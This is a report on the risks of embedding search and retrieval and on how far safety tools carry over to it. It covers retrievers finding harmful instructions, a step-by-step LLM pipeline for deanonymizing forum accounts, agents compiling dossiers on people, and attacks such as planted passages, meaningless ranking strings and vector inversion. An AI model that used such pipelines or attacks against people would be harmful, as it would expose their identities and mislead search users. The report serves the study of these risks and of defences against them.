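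In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation for two other models. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. Whichever article came first was best represented in the document's embedding. One of the models gave the first 128 tokens the most attention, and spreading its attention more evenly made later articles easier to find.

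Training data may be partly responsible here too. Zeng and colleagues note that the relevant part of an MS MARCO passage tends to be near the start. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites research attributing the bias to contrastive training and the habit of putting the main point first. Operators can reduce the problem by splitting documents into chunks of 512 tokens or fewer.

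### English in mixed-language documents

Schuhmacher and colleagues also mixed languages within a document, using six in all. English articles remained well represented even in later positions, where German ones did worse. Length may have helped the English articles, since the versions in other languages were 25 to 37 percent shorter on average. But one model also represented Chinese articles well, although they were 31 percent shorter than the English ones. A German article on a mixed-language newspaper page could therefore be harder to find than an English one. The experiment didn't test whether a search ranks separate English documents above equally relevant German ones.

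### Effects on human authors and future training data

Source bias could let a machine rewrite of someone's article outrank the original. The experiments tested this on matched pairs in test collections, but did not measure how many readers human authors lose on a live search engine. Wang and colleagues predict that authors will become less willing to write and warn that the "existing content ecosystem may collapse".

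Xion and Nejdl predict a feedback loop in which retrievers learn from a web containing more machine-written text and then favour such text even more. They measured one step of this loop and found that retrievers trained on machine-written passages favoured machine-written text in seven of eight tests. None of these studies measured the whole loop, from higher rankings to more copying, then to new training data and a stronger preference.

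Wang and colleagues note that rewritten documents can be more coherent and pleasant to read, so correcting the bias by favouring human originals might protect authors but give some readers a less clear text.

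## Can search and embeddings serve people who intend harm?

Embedding search can find dangerous instructions about as readily as harmless facts, and it can help link an anonymous account to a named person. In both cases the search works as designed, and the harm comes from the user's intent. The evidence is stronger for linking accounts, although the best results also need a text-generating model to check the search's matches.

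### Searching for dangerous material

In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested whether retrievers find the right passage for a harmful request. They used 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection for testing whether chatbots refuse them. The requests concern computer crime, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal acts. The researchers had a language model with little safety training write a document answering each request. They cut these documents into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed them with passages from Wikipedia.

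Six retrievers then searched the mixture. DPR and Contriever are older models, and the other four are built on large language models. For comparison, the researchers also ran two sets of harmless questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Retriever | Right passage first, harmful requests, percent | Any harmful passage first, percent | Right passage first, Natural Questions, percent | Right passage first, TriviaQA, percent |
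|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16 | 43 | 45 | 53 |
| Contriever | 50 | 91 | 41 | 53 |
| LLM2Vec | 61 | 99 | 51 | 67 |
| NV-Embed | 59 | 98 | 60 | 72 |
| Promptriever | 49 | 99 | 50 | 67 |
| BGE-en-icl | 53 | 94 | 63 | 75 |

LLM2Vec ranked the right passage first for 61.35 percent of the harmful requests, the highest rate of any retriever tested. Five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage of some kind first for more than 90 percent of requests. This second figure is less striking given that most of the requests ask how to do something and Wikipedia contains few how-to guides, so the harmful passages had little competition.

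Finding the right passage is a harder test, and the 61 percent figure may understate how useful the results were. At least 24 of the requests concern bombs, for example, and a passage written for one of them presumably counted as wrong for the others even if it was relevant to them.

The experiment's main weakness is its machine-written passages. The model wrote each document directly from the request, so the two probably match more closely than a request and a real web page would. Many retrievers also favour machine-written text, which would help the harmful passages outrank Wikipedia but wouldn't help a retriever choose among them. The researchers used a safety classifier to check that the passages were harmful, but that doesn't show that the instructions would work.

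A second experiment tested detailed requests with Promptriever, which accepts instructions about what a relevant document should contain. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers generated ten passages and a detailed query describing each one. The matching passage had an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is the top. If the ten passages had filled the first ten places in random order, the average would have been 4.5. The detail therefore helped, but the model that wrote each query had already read the passage, an advantage a real searcher doesn't have.

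BehnamGhader and colleagues also gave retrieved passages to chatbots. When they gave Meta's Llama 3 ten passages, a classifier flagged its answers to 67 percent of the requests as harmful.

### Why safety training barely carried over

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. LLM2Vec still placed the right passage in its top five results for 82 percent of the harmful requests tested, and Promptriever did so for 78 percent.

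Refusal training changes the text a model generates, but an embedding model outputs vectors instead of text. Contrastive training rewards the model for placing a query close to its matching passage, and the usual loss does not penalise good matches for harmful queries. A top-k search also returns k passages for every query, including harmful ones, unless the operator sets a minimum score.

This also helps explain why better retrievers tend to do better on both harmless and harmful requests, since answering either kind depends on representing the query's subject precisely. Measured on their top five results, all four retrievers built on large language models beat both older ones on all three sets of queries.

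BehnamGhader and colleagues overstate the correlation between retrievers' performance on harmless and harmful requests when they call it strong. Based on their figures for first results, performance on harmful requests has a correlation of 0.48 with performance on Natural Questions and 0.66 with performance on TriviaQA, the two harmless sets. Much of that correlation comes from DPR's very low score on harmful requests. BGE-en-icl was the best retriever on both harmless sets but only third on the harmful one.

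### Embedding the likely answer

Some of the same researchers later tried to bring refusals into the embedding. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, represent a query by the answer that a language model would probably give to it. They train the system as follows:

1. The language model answers 160,000 ordinary questions and instructions.
2. An existing embedding model turns each answer into a vector e.
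3. The researchers add ten special tokens to the end of each question and train them, along with some small extra networks, to produce a vector ê close to e. The quantity to reduce is ‖e − ê‖².
4. A second loss trains the special tokens to hold enough information for the language model to reconstruct its answer.

The language model's own weights don't change. At search time, the system computes ê in a single pass without generating the answer. If the model would refuse a request, the request's vector should be closer to the vectors of refusals than to those of instructions.

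The researchers tested this on the same 520 harmful requests. *ULME* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) then tested a related method that trains one model both to write answers and to produce embeddings that anticipate them. The table shows how often each system placed the right harmful passage in the top five, so lower rates are safer.

| Size of Qwen3 model | Ordinary embedding (LLM2Vec), percent | LLM2Vec-Gen, percent | ULME, percent |
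|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 46.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| 4 billion | 50.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 |
| 8 billion | 54.2 | 45.0 | 43.2 |

LLM2Vec-Gen lowered harmful retrieval at every model size, but larger models still retrieved more harmful content than smaller ones. The largest model with the new method retrieved harmful content about as well as the 1.7-billion-parameter model without it. The baseline was also a fairly weak retriever, because this version of LLM2Vec was trained without labelled pairs of queries and passages. The LLM2Vec model in the 2025 experiment was trained with such pairs and reached 82 percent.

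ULME's further 1.8-point improvement on the largest model amounts to about nine requests out of 520, which could be chance. Its ordinary retrieval score, which is more informative, rose from 43.4 to 52.3 while harmful retrieval stayed level or fell slightly. A retriever can therefore improve at harmless searches without improving at harmful ones.

For images, *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes a model trained to steer unsafe queries towards harmless pictures and captions, and reports a large drop in harmful first results. Methods like these can only help where the operator chooses the model, because anyone searching their own collection can instead download one of the six retrievers from the 2025 experiment.

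### If the material is already public

A retriever can only return passages that are already in the corpus, so one could argue that it creates no new danger. This argument is strong for the 2025 experiment, because a freely available model wrote every harmful passage and anyone could have asked that model directly.

Precise search plausibly saves effort, even when the harmful material is already public. A person who doesn't know the technical terms can describe the aim in ordinary words, and can use a detailed query to find the one guide that suits the materials at hand. But BehnamGhader and colleagues didn't measure the saving. They didn't compare the six retrievers with keyword search, or ask people to complete a task with and without the retrievers. It is therefore unknown how much embedding search adds to the danger of public material.

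Courts have accepted a similar argument about personal information. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) cites a 2014 case in which the EU's highest court made Google remove an old newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, even though the notice was public. The American legal term for the same idea is practical obscurity, meaning that public facts can still have some protection because they are hard to find and put together. Researchers have measured how much less effort it now takes to do this with personal information.

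### Authorship embeddings

An authorship embedding is a vector that represents how a person writes, so that texts by the same writer are close together even when their subjects differ. *PART* (2022) sets out the training goal. Take two documents by each of N writers, and let E and E′ hold the embeddings of the first and second documents. Ideally,

S(E, E′) = I

where S is the table of cosine similarities between every vector in E and every vector in E′, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two texts by the same writer would score 1, and texts by different writers would score 0.

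One person's style varies from text to text, and different people can write alike, so real scores fall between these extremes. An authorship embedding can therefore shorten a list of suspects, but a high score doesn't prove that two texts have the same author.

In *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) trained a model of this kind on social media posts and their metadata. The model accepts anything from a single post to months of activity, and it works on accounts outside its training data. To look for a person's other accounts, an investigator embeds the known account and retrieves its nearest neighbours. Training needs no human labels, so anyone with a large collection of posts could build such a model.

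### Matching with embeddings alone

General-purpose embeddings can link a person's texts too, partly because people keep returning to the same subjects. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines services that forward customers' messages to a chatbot company without names or IP addresses. The company still reads the messages and could compare them with those of its registered users.

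The researchers used Gemini Embedding 2 to embed real conversations and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. The attack matched each of these to the nearest older conversation and attributed it to that conversation's owner, or to nobody if the two were too far apart. They set the cutoff so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10 percent of the people who had no older conversations on file.

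At that setting, the attack correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers using coding assistants. In a more general collection of chats, with 500 to 1,500 known users, it did so for up to 10 percent of users. Programmers may be easier to identify because they often work on one project for months, although the researchers had removed file paths and project names. Rewriting the messages in a uniform style or removing identifying details made almost no difference.

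An error rate of 10 percent is too high for naming people. Suppose 1,000 people use an anonymous service and the chatbot company has older conversations from 100 of them. Based on the general-chat results, the attack would correctly identify about ten of those 100, but it could wrongly match up to 90 of the other 900.

### What a reasoning model adds

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, reduced such errors by having text-writing models check the candidates. Their main test used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed names, web links and other direct identifiers from these people's forum accounts, then tried to find each account among about 89,000:

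1. A text-writing model condenses each account's posts into a short biography, and does the same for each LinkedIn profile.
2. An embedding model turns the biographies into vectors, and a search returns the 100 accounts nearest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A fairly cheap text-writing model picks the most likely of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, compares the chosen pair in detail and gives a confidence score.
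5. The attack makes a guess only if the score is above a threshold.

Two measures describe the result:

precision = correct guesses / all guesses
recall = correct guesses / all people whose account is there to find

Precision is the share of the attack's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of people it correctly identifies. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. At 99 percent precision, the full attack had a recall of 45.1 percent. It correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people, named the wrong account for four or five, and made no guess for the rest.

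| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on 332 attributes, such as employer and city | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 |

The reasoning models doubled recall at 90 percent precision and raised it tenfold at 99 percent. Embeddings are good at finding plausible candidates but poor at showing which match is certain. The version without reasoning judged certainty by the gap between the best and second-best similarity scores, but two software engineers in the same city can easily have similar scores. The reasoning models could compare specific details, though only among the 100 accounts the search had found.

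The row for embedding search alone doesn't fully isolate the embedding model, because a text-writing model wrote the biographies that the search compared. The 45.1 percent figure may also vary between runs. In a separate test of how the number of accounts affects the attack, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

In that test, reasoning also helped more as the number of accounts grew. At 90 percent precision, going from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 lowered recall from 47.6 to 26.6 percent for embedding search alone, and from 68.3 to 55.2 percent with reasoning. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives recall of about 12 percent for embedding search alone and about 45 percent with reasoning, but nobody has tested the attack at that size.

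Another experiment measured the embedding search's contribution more directly. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later account, with a year's gap between them, and hid the later accounts among 10,000. For about 80 percent of users, the embedding search placed the right account among the 15 nearest. Adding a reasoning step, and then a tournament in which a model compared the proposed matches two at a time, identified about a third of users at 99 percent precision, roughly double the recall of embedding search alone.

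People who post more are easier to identify. In a test that matched film fans across Reddit communities at 90 percent precision, the attack identified 3.1 percent of those who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

### When most people have no matching account

Real searches would be harder than these tests. People who publicly link their forum account to LinkedIn are probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in the main tests also had an account to find, whereas many people in a real search would have none. If π is the share of people who do have one, then

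precision = πT / [πT + πF + (1 − π)U]

where T is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, F is the share whom it matches to the wrong account, and U is the share of people without an account whom it matches to somebody anyway. When π is small, even a tiny U produces more wrong guesses than right ones.

Lermen and colleagues tested too few people to support their calculation that one version of the Reddit attack would keep a recall of at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account. To reach that precision, the attack could wrongly match only about one in a million people without a matching account, and they tested about 5,000 such people. Even if none of the 5,000 were wrongly matched, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2 percent. The attack is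 a clear danger to someone whose account is probably in the collection, but it's much less certain that it could search a whole population without misidentifying many people.

### Agents that search the web

AI agents can also look for a person on the open web. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, without their names or other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), at 90 percent precision and a cost of $1 to $4 per person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could match anonymous Netflix ratings to people. When given the least information, the agents identified 79.2 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

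In December 2026 Paleka and colleagues reported that agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers also rated dossiers that an agent wrote about them as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile one.

These results are good evidence that identifying people has become much cheaper, but they provide little evidence about embeddings. Web search engines may use embeddings internally, and outsiders can't separate the embeddings' contribution from that of the agent's reasoning. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not systematically measured how much web search itself adds.

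### Surveillance, censorship and moderation

There is little public evidence that governments use language-model embeddings for surveillance. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies "appear to be using AI" to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably map relationships and identify targets. It describes this work as almost entirely secret, and its main findings don't mention embeddings. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, but this is a prediction.

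Content moderation is better documented. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025), presented by an engineer at TikTok, describes a search system the company already uses to respond quickly to new trends in harmful content. Given a few examples of a scam, such a system can find similar posts before anyone trains a new classifier. A censor could do the same with examples of political criticism, because the similarity calculation is identical.

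Account linking also has good uses: it can help a platform recognise a fraudster who returns under a new name, and help scholars investigate who wrote a disputed text. Moderators, fraud investigators and the reporters searching the Epstein records also need retrievers that find descriptions of crimes. They couldn't rely on a retriever that returned harmless results for every harmful query, so a platform that adopted one for the public might have to keep an unrestricted one for its own investigators.

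## Which safety tools made for text generation still work here?

Content classifiers and red-teaming work fairly well for search, though both need changes. Refusal training has had only a modest effect on text search so far. Embedding models don't write out any reasoning, so it can't be monitored. Hardly any of these tools help once someone has copied a database of vectors.

### What the tools assume

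When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the company has several chances to prevent harm. Safety training may have taught the model to decline. A filter can check the request and the answer, and the service can withhold the answer before the user sees it. If the user keeps trying, the company can close the account. These tools depend on a readable output, a model able to decline, a chance to block the output, and an identifiable user. In every harm covered so far, at least one of these is missing.

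| | Stolen vectors | Planted passages | Biased ranking | Harmful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable output | No, only numbers | Yes | Yes, but the harm is in the order | Yes |
| Model able to decline | No | No | No | Not by default |
| Moment to block | Only before the theft | At indexing or before display | Before display, but no single item is wrong | Before display, on a hosted service |
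| Identifiable user | No | Sometimes, whoever submitted the text | Yes, but the user did nothing wrong | Only on a hosted service |

A thief can work on stolen vectors on a private computer, where the operator's filters can't check anything. With planted passages and biased ranking, the query itself is harmless. For example, a recruiter's search for an accountant contains nothing that should be refused, even if the resulting list is unfair.

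### Training a retriever to refuse

A chatbot can write a refusal, but a retriever returns whatever is nearest to the query, so developers have to change which items are nearest to make the retriever refuse.

BehnamGhader and colleagues tried this with LLM2Vec-Gen, which places a query near the answer a language model would probably give. Across four sizes of Qwen3 model, the share of harmful requests for which the right passage appeared in the top five results fell by 16 to 23 percent. Ordinary search quality hardly changed. On a standard benchmark, the largest model's retrieval score rose from 42.7 to 43.3, and the second-largest model's fell from 41.1 to 39.8.

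The embeddings do encode the refusals. LLM2Vec-Gen can turn its internal representation of a query back into words, and for a request for a video tutorial on committing fraud, it produced an apology and a statement that such tutorials are illegal. Harmful retrieval may have fallen so little because a refusal that mentions fraud is still a text about fraud. The test collection contained only harmful passages and Wikipedia extracts, so it probably had little else on the subject to return.

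Researchers have achieved much larger reductions for pictures by training on examples of where a harmful query should go. *ShieldCLIP* starts from the image-and-text model CLIP and keeps an unchanged copy of it for reference. Safe captions and pictures stay close to their original vectors. For an unsafe item x, the training aims for

E(x) ≈ E₀(c(x))

where E is the model in training, E₀ is the unchanged copy and c(x) is a safe counterpart of x, such as an ordinary version of the same scene. The table shows how often an unsafe query returned a harmful item first.

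| Query and collection | CLIP, percent | ShieldCLIP, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Text, new collection | 95.2 | 3.5 |
| Text, older collection | 90.9 | 14.4 |
| Picture, new collection | 95.4 | 20.8 |
| Picture, older collection | 90.5 | 22.6 |

These collections suit the method because each harmful item has a safe counterpart that the search can return instead. But the result also held when the researchers mixed real unsafe pictures with safe ones from the web. On three such mixtures, the share of text queries that returned a harmful first result fell from 48–57 percent to 0.3 percent or less.

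The improvement depended on careful labels. The training data came from a program that rewrote safe captions around a harmful idea and drew pictures from them. In 39 percent of the pairs, only the caption or only the picture was unsafe. When the researchers labelled everything the program made as unsafe, the share of text queries on the new collection that returned a harmful first result rose from 3.5 to 14.1 percent.

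A model can also be safe for one kind of query and not for another. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) describes an earlier model that redirects unsafe queries to safe results. In the ShieldCLIP comparison, on a collection of nude pictures, that earlier model returned no harmful first results for text queries. For picture queries, its first result was harmful 70.3 percent of the time, which is worse than the 65.6 percent for CLIP with no safety training.

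A text retriever trained the same way would need a safe counterpart for every harmful passage. A violent caption is easy to rewrite as a peaceful one, but the right result for a bomb recipe search is less obvious.

Another approach lowers the scores of particular documents. *Neural Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) trains ranking models to give low scores to chosen query-document pairs, with a second loss to keep the other rankings as they were. *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (2024) adds a substitute document to fill the gap in the ranking. Both methods remove what the model learned about a match but leave the document in the collection. An operator who already knows a document is dangerous can delete it, so these methods are more useful for privacy requests about training data than for preventing harmful search.

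### Returning nothing

An operator can also set a minimum similarity score, so that a search returns nothing if no passage reaches it. This removes irrelevant results but not harmful ones, because a dangerous request and a passage that answers it will score high. A minimum score could work as a refusal only if training had first moved the embeddings of dangerous requests away from those of every passage in the collection.

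Even for filtering out irrelevant results, the right minimum similarity score is hard to find. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, includes an example query about the Maserati MC12 sports car that uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The query returned three passages with a minimum of 0.60 and one with 0.65. It returned none with 0.70, because the best passage scored 0.697. At 0.70, even well-written queries often returned nothing.

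A minimum similarity score chosen for one embedding model doesn't suit another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of test pairs as similar with one model and 84.5 percent with another. Across six models, between 29.0 and 73.4 percent of the accepted pairs were in fact similar. Calibration reduces this problem by fitting a curve for each model that converts its raw scores to a common scale. After calibration, between 78.9 and 85.9 percent of the pairs accepted at the same threshold were similar for every model. An operator who changes models without recalibrating could unknowingly change how often the search returns nothing.

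A more flexible method uses several scores together. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (2024) describes a small regression model that estimates the quality of a list of results from the reranker's scores. If the estimate is low, the system withholds the list. The method was tested mainly on lists of ten documents. It couldn't be tested on the first stage of search because the usual test collections don't label enough documents.

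Missing labels also make abstention hard to score. Test collections mark a few passages as correct and treat the rest as wrong, so a search that returns an unmarked passage containing the answer is scored as making a mistake. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) measured how often this happens in conversations where a system answers from retrieved passages. Among cases labelled as having no correct passage, a language model judged that the answer was actually missing in 68 percent with keyword search and 10 percent with the strongest retriever. Training that retriever to return nothing in all these cases would mostly teach it to withhold good results.

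### Checking queries, pages and results

A content classifier is a model that labels a text safe or unsafe. In a search system, it can check the query, each passage when the operator adds it to the index, or the results just before the user sees them. Checking queries takes one run per search. Checking passages at indexing takes one run per passage and adds no delay to searches. Checking results takes up to one run per result in each search, but it covers only the texts that someone is about to read.

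*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how well Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier performs on queries and on pages. The test used 577 harmful requests, each paired with a real web page on the same subject, plus 488 harmless pairs. About half of the pages paired with harmful requests opposed the harmful act, and the others directly enabled it.

| Text checked | Flagged as unsafe, percent |
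|---|---|
| Harmful request | 97.1 |
| Page that enables the act | 53.7 |
| Page that opposes the act | 37.0 |
| Harmful request and page together | 86.1 |
| Harmless request | 0 |
| Harmless page | 0.4 |

The classifier was very good at recognising harmful requests, although the intent was usually plain in the test set. It was much worse on pages. A filter with these error rates, applied at indexing, would let through nearly half of the pages that enable harm and remove more than a third of those that argue against it. In a separate run with a different set-up, the classifier flagged 39.4 percent of the pages that enable harm and 18.8 percent of those that argue against it. Adding the page to the request didn't help, since the classifier flagged fewer pairs than requests alone.

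Even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would cause trouble in a large index. Suppose an index holds ten million harmless pages and 1,000 that enable harm. At the rates in the table, the filter would flag about 540 of the 1,000, along with about 40,000 harmless pages. Only about one flagged page in 75 would be dangerous, so the operator would have to either add a second check or lose many harmless pages. The 0.4 percent rate is based on just two false alarms in 488 pages, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

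Newer classifiers do better on some tests. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares moderation systems on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. The strict setting of Qwen3Guard caught 99 percent of the cybercrime exchanges and 93 percent of the privacy ones, while OpenAI's moderation model caught 90 percent and 46 percent. These tests used text written by chatbots, and a long web page with one dangerous paragraph may be harder. Results also vary a lot with the test. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 percent of Nawal and colleagues' harmful requests, but *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that it missed 34.5 percent of a more varied set of harmful items and that Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. This is partly because some of the items that each classifier missed involved kinds of harm that its documentation doesn't cover.

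A query check can't catch harm that appears only in the results. Someone who asks whether a supplement cures an illness has no bad intent but may get dangerous advice. In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada tried to predict from health queries alone how prominent relevant but misleading pages would be in the results. They had GPT-4o rate each query from 1 to 5 for qualities such as controversy and likely misinformation. The ratings correlated with the measured harm at 0.26 to 0.45 for keyword search, and at 0.15 to 0.35 when a neural reranker reordered the results. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in harm, which might justify a warning above the results but not blocking the search.

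Query checks seem to matter more when an AI agent does the searching. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that agents making unsafe searches also tended to give harmful answers, and that controlling the query worked better than controlling the documents. Filtering either alone reduced harmful answers only slightly and usually made answers less helpful. The agent can still write something harmful from safe documents, and that harm arises during text generation.

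Classifiers can also look for signs that someone made a page to manipulate the search. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a filter that caught 80.4 percent of such pages while wrongly removing 0.5 percent of ordinary results. Each search considered 100 results, so the filter would remove about one ordinary result in every two searches. The researchers measured these rates on the same data they used to set the filter's threshold, and its training data included all four kinds of manipulated page in the experiment, so it could perform worse on new kinds. The search system used keywords and an older vector method, not a modern embedding model.

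A classifier that checks text for harmful content can't detect a biased ranking of résumés, because each résumé is harmless. It also can't process a stolen embedding vector.

### Red-teaming a ranked list

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A chatbot's red team tries to get a harmful answer. With a search system, the team tries to get a document to a particular position in the results, and with stolen vectors, it tries to reconstruct the original text. The team must therefore decide in advance what counts as a successful attack.

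*NONSENSE* (2026), a study of meaningless strings that embedding models rank above real evidence, shows how to red-team rankings. In the study, an attack succeeds only if the string ranks first. The researchers also tried blank and random strings, which almost never succeeded, so the collection alone doesn't explain why the crafted strings did. Text that repeated the query's words also succeeded, but it ranked first in an ordinary keyword search too. Without these comparisons, a red team could mistake keyword spam for a flaw in the embedding model.

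First place is a strict measure, and a user who reads ten results can be misled by the fourth. Yin and colleagues instead count how many planted passages appear in the top k, which is

|top k ∩ planted|

A defence should make this number small but still return the ordinary results, since a search that returned nothing would score zero.

Reconstruction scores need a baseline too, such as the same attack's score on random vectors. Word overlap can understate the damage, so a red team working for a hospital should also count the names and diagnoses the attack recovers.

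A small test can't show that an attack rarely succeeds. If 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 6 percent, because at that rate all 50 would fail nearly one time in 20. A red team can also miss an attack by stopping too early. A team that tried only the first guess of the vec2text inversion attack, without any rounds of correction, would have declared the vectors safe.

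Red-teaming transfers best, and researchers already do a lot of it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 papers and classified 28.4 percent of the security literature as work on poisoning attacks, 14.9 percent as general defence frameworks and 10.4 percent as privacy protection. Red-teaming also works for bias, even though there is no attacker, if the team submits copies of a résumé that differ only in the name and compares where they rank.

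### Reading the model's reasoning

Some text-generation models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. An embedding model turns a text into a vector in one pass, so it produces no written reasoning to check. Neither does a reranker that outputs the probability of "yes".

LLM2Vec-Gen comes closest to an exception, because its representations can be decoded into text. A language model acting as judge rated that text a sensible reply to the query more than 81 percent of the time. The figure was near zero without the part of the training that teaches the model to reconstruct its answer. An operator could read the decoded text to see how the model had interpreted a query. But the text is decoded from ten internal vectors that the model later combines into one, so the operator would have to store those ten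 vectors as well. The text also shows only what the query's vector represents, not why one document ranked above another.

If an agent runs the search, a monitor can read its written reasoning and its queries. These could show that the agent is looking for someone's home address, for example, but they don't show how the retriever chose the results.

### Splitting a vector into features

No single number in an embedding has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the embedding as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each remaining one stands for something a person can name. *Xetrieval* (2026) gives the usual form. For an embedding x,

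c = g(x) and x̂ = Wc + b

where g is the network that produces the list of features c, each column of W is the direction in the vector space that belongs to one feature, and b is a constant. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖², the error in rebuilding the original embedding, while allowing only a few entries of c to be above zero. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of it.

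This makes it possible to break a similarity score into parts. Leaving out b and the rebuilding error, the dot product of a query q and a document d is

q · d ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ(q) cⱼ(d) (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Suppose a feature for heart failure has the value 0.8 in the query and 0.9 in the document, and its direction has length 1. It contributes 0.72 to the score. If a feature for women's names contributed 0.02 to a résumé's score, an auditor could see that too, and a gap of that size can matter near a cutoff.

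*Explanations that Transfer* (November 2026) tested the idea on medical search. The researchers left the embedding model unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder on its vectors for medical queries and documents. The training loss had one term for reconstructing the vectors and another for pulling matching queries and documents together. They checked the written description of each feature by using it to predict whether the feature would be active on a given text, which is a much better test than asking whether the description sounds plausible. They report that the features could be interpreted and remained useful on collections outside the training data, and that they could show which features had made a document rank first.

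The explanation applies to a search that compares the feature lists, which may rank documents differently from a search that uses the original embeddings. If an operator keeps the original search, the explanation describes only an approximation of it. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) addresses this by measuring how much search quality remains when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals.

Operators can also use features to change an embedding. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) expands the 1,024 numbers of an E5 embedding into a much longer list of features, and describes adjusting single features to shift the meaning. In principle, an operator could turn down a feature for a group of names before ranking applicants. The experiments covered understanding and steering embeddings in general, so they don't show that adjusting features would make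 a ranking fairer or reveal a planted passage.

### Erasing a concept from a vector

Linear concept erasure removes one known trait, such as gender or language, from a set of embeddings. It extends the older method of subtracting a single gender direction. A widely used version, LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible while making the average embedding the same for every group. No linear classifier (one that uses a weighted sum of the vector's entries) can then predict the group from the embedding better than a constant guess.

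This has a useful consequence for search. If every group has the same average embedding μ, its average score against any job description d is

average of (x · d) = (average of x) · d = μ · d

so the groups' average scores are equal for every vacancy, including ones the operator has never seen. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards can bring back a small difference.

Two groups with the same average score can still be shortlisted at different rates. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, but the second group's standard deviation is 1.2 times as large. A cutoff that admits 1 percent of the first group then admits about 2.6 percent of the second, so a recruiter who reads only the very top of the list could see a large imbalance.

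*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) gives an example in which erasure clearly helped. The researchers embedded summaries of Swiss court cases in several languages and, for each summary, searched for its counterpart about the same case. A summary's language affected which other summaries its embedding was close to. Erasing language from the embeddings helped the search find the counterpart more often for every embedding model and setting except one, where it had already found every counterpart. The researchers also tested the erased embeddings on unrelated tasks, because erasing one trait can remove useful information.

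Linear erasure can correct average scores in a search, but it won't stop someone who steals the vectors from working out the erased trait. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applied the linear method LEACE to GloVe, an older model that gives each word one vector, and then trained a more flexible classifier to predict gender. The classifier was right 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stronger erasure methods reduced this to between 53 and 54 percent, but they also damaged the vectors. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and people's ratings of how alike two words are fell from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58, while LEACE lowered it only to 0.69.

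### Whom logs and rate limits catch

A hosted search service can record who sent each query and limit how many queries an account may send. This catches people who need many queries, such as an attacker who collects thousands of result lists to train an imitation of the hidden model. It also gives the operator a record of harmful searches by customers with verified accounts.

Limits on how many texts an account can send work less well on services that sell embeddings. An inversion attack can need around five million training texts, and an account limited to 1,000 a day would take more than 13 years to send them. But ordinary customers with large archives also send millions of texts, so a company can't set the limit that low without losing customers. An attacker who only wants to identify the embedding model may need a few queries, too few for any limit to prevent.

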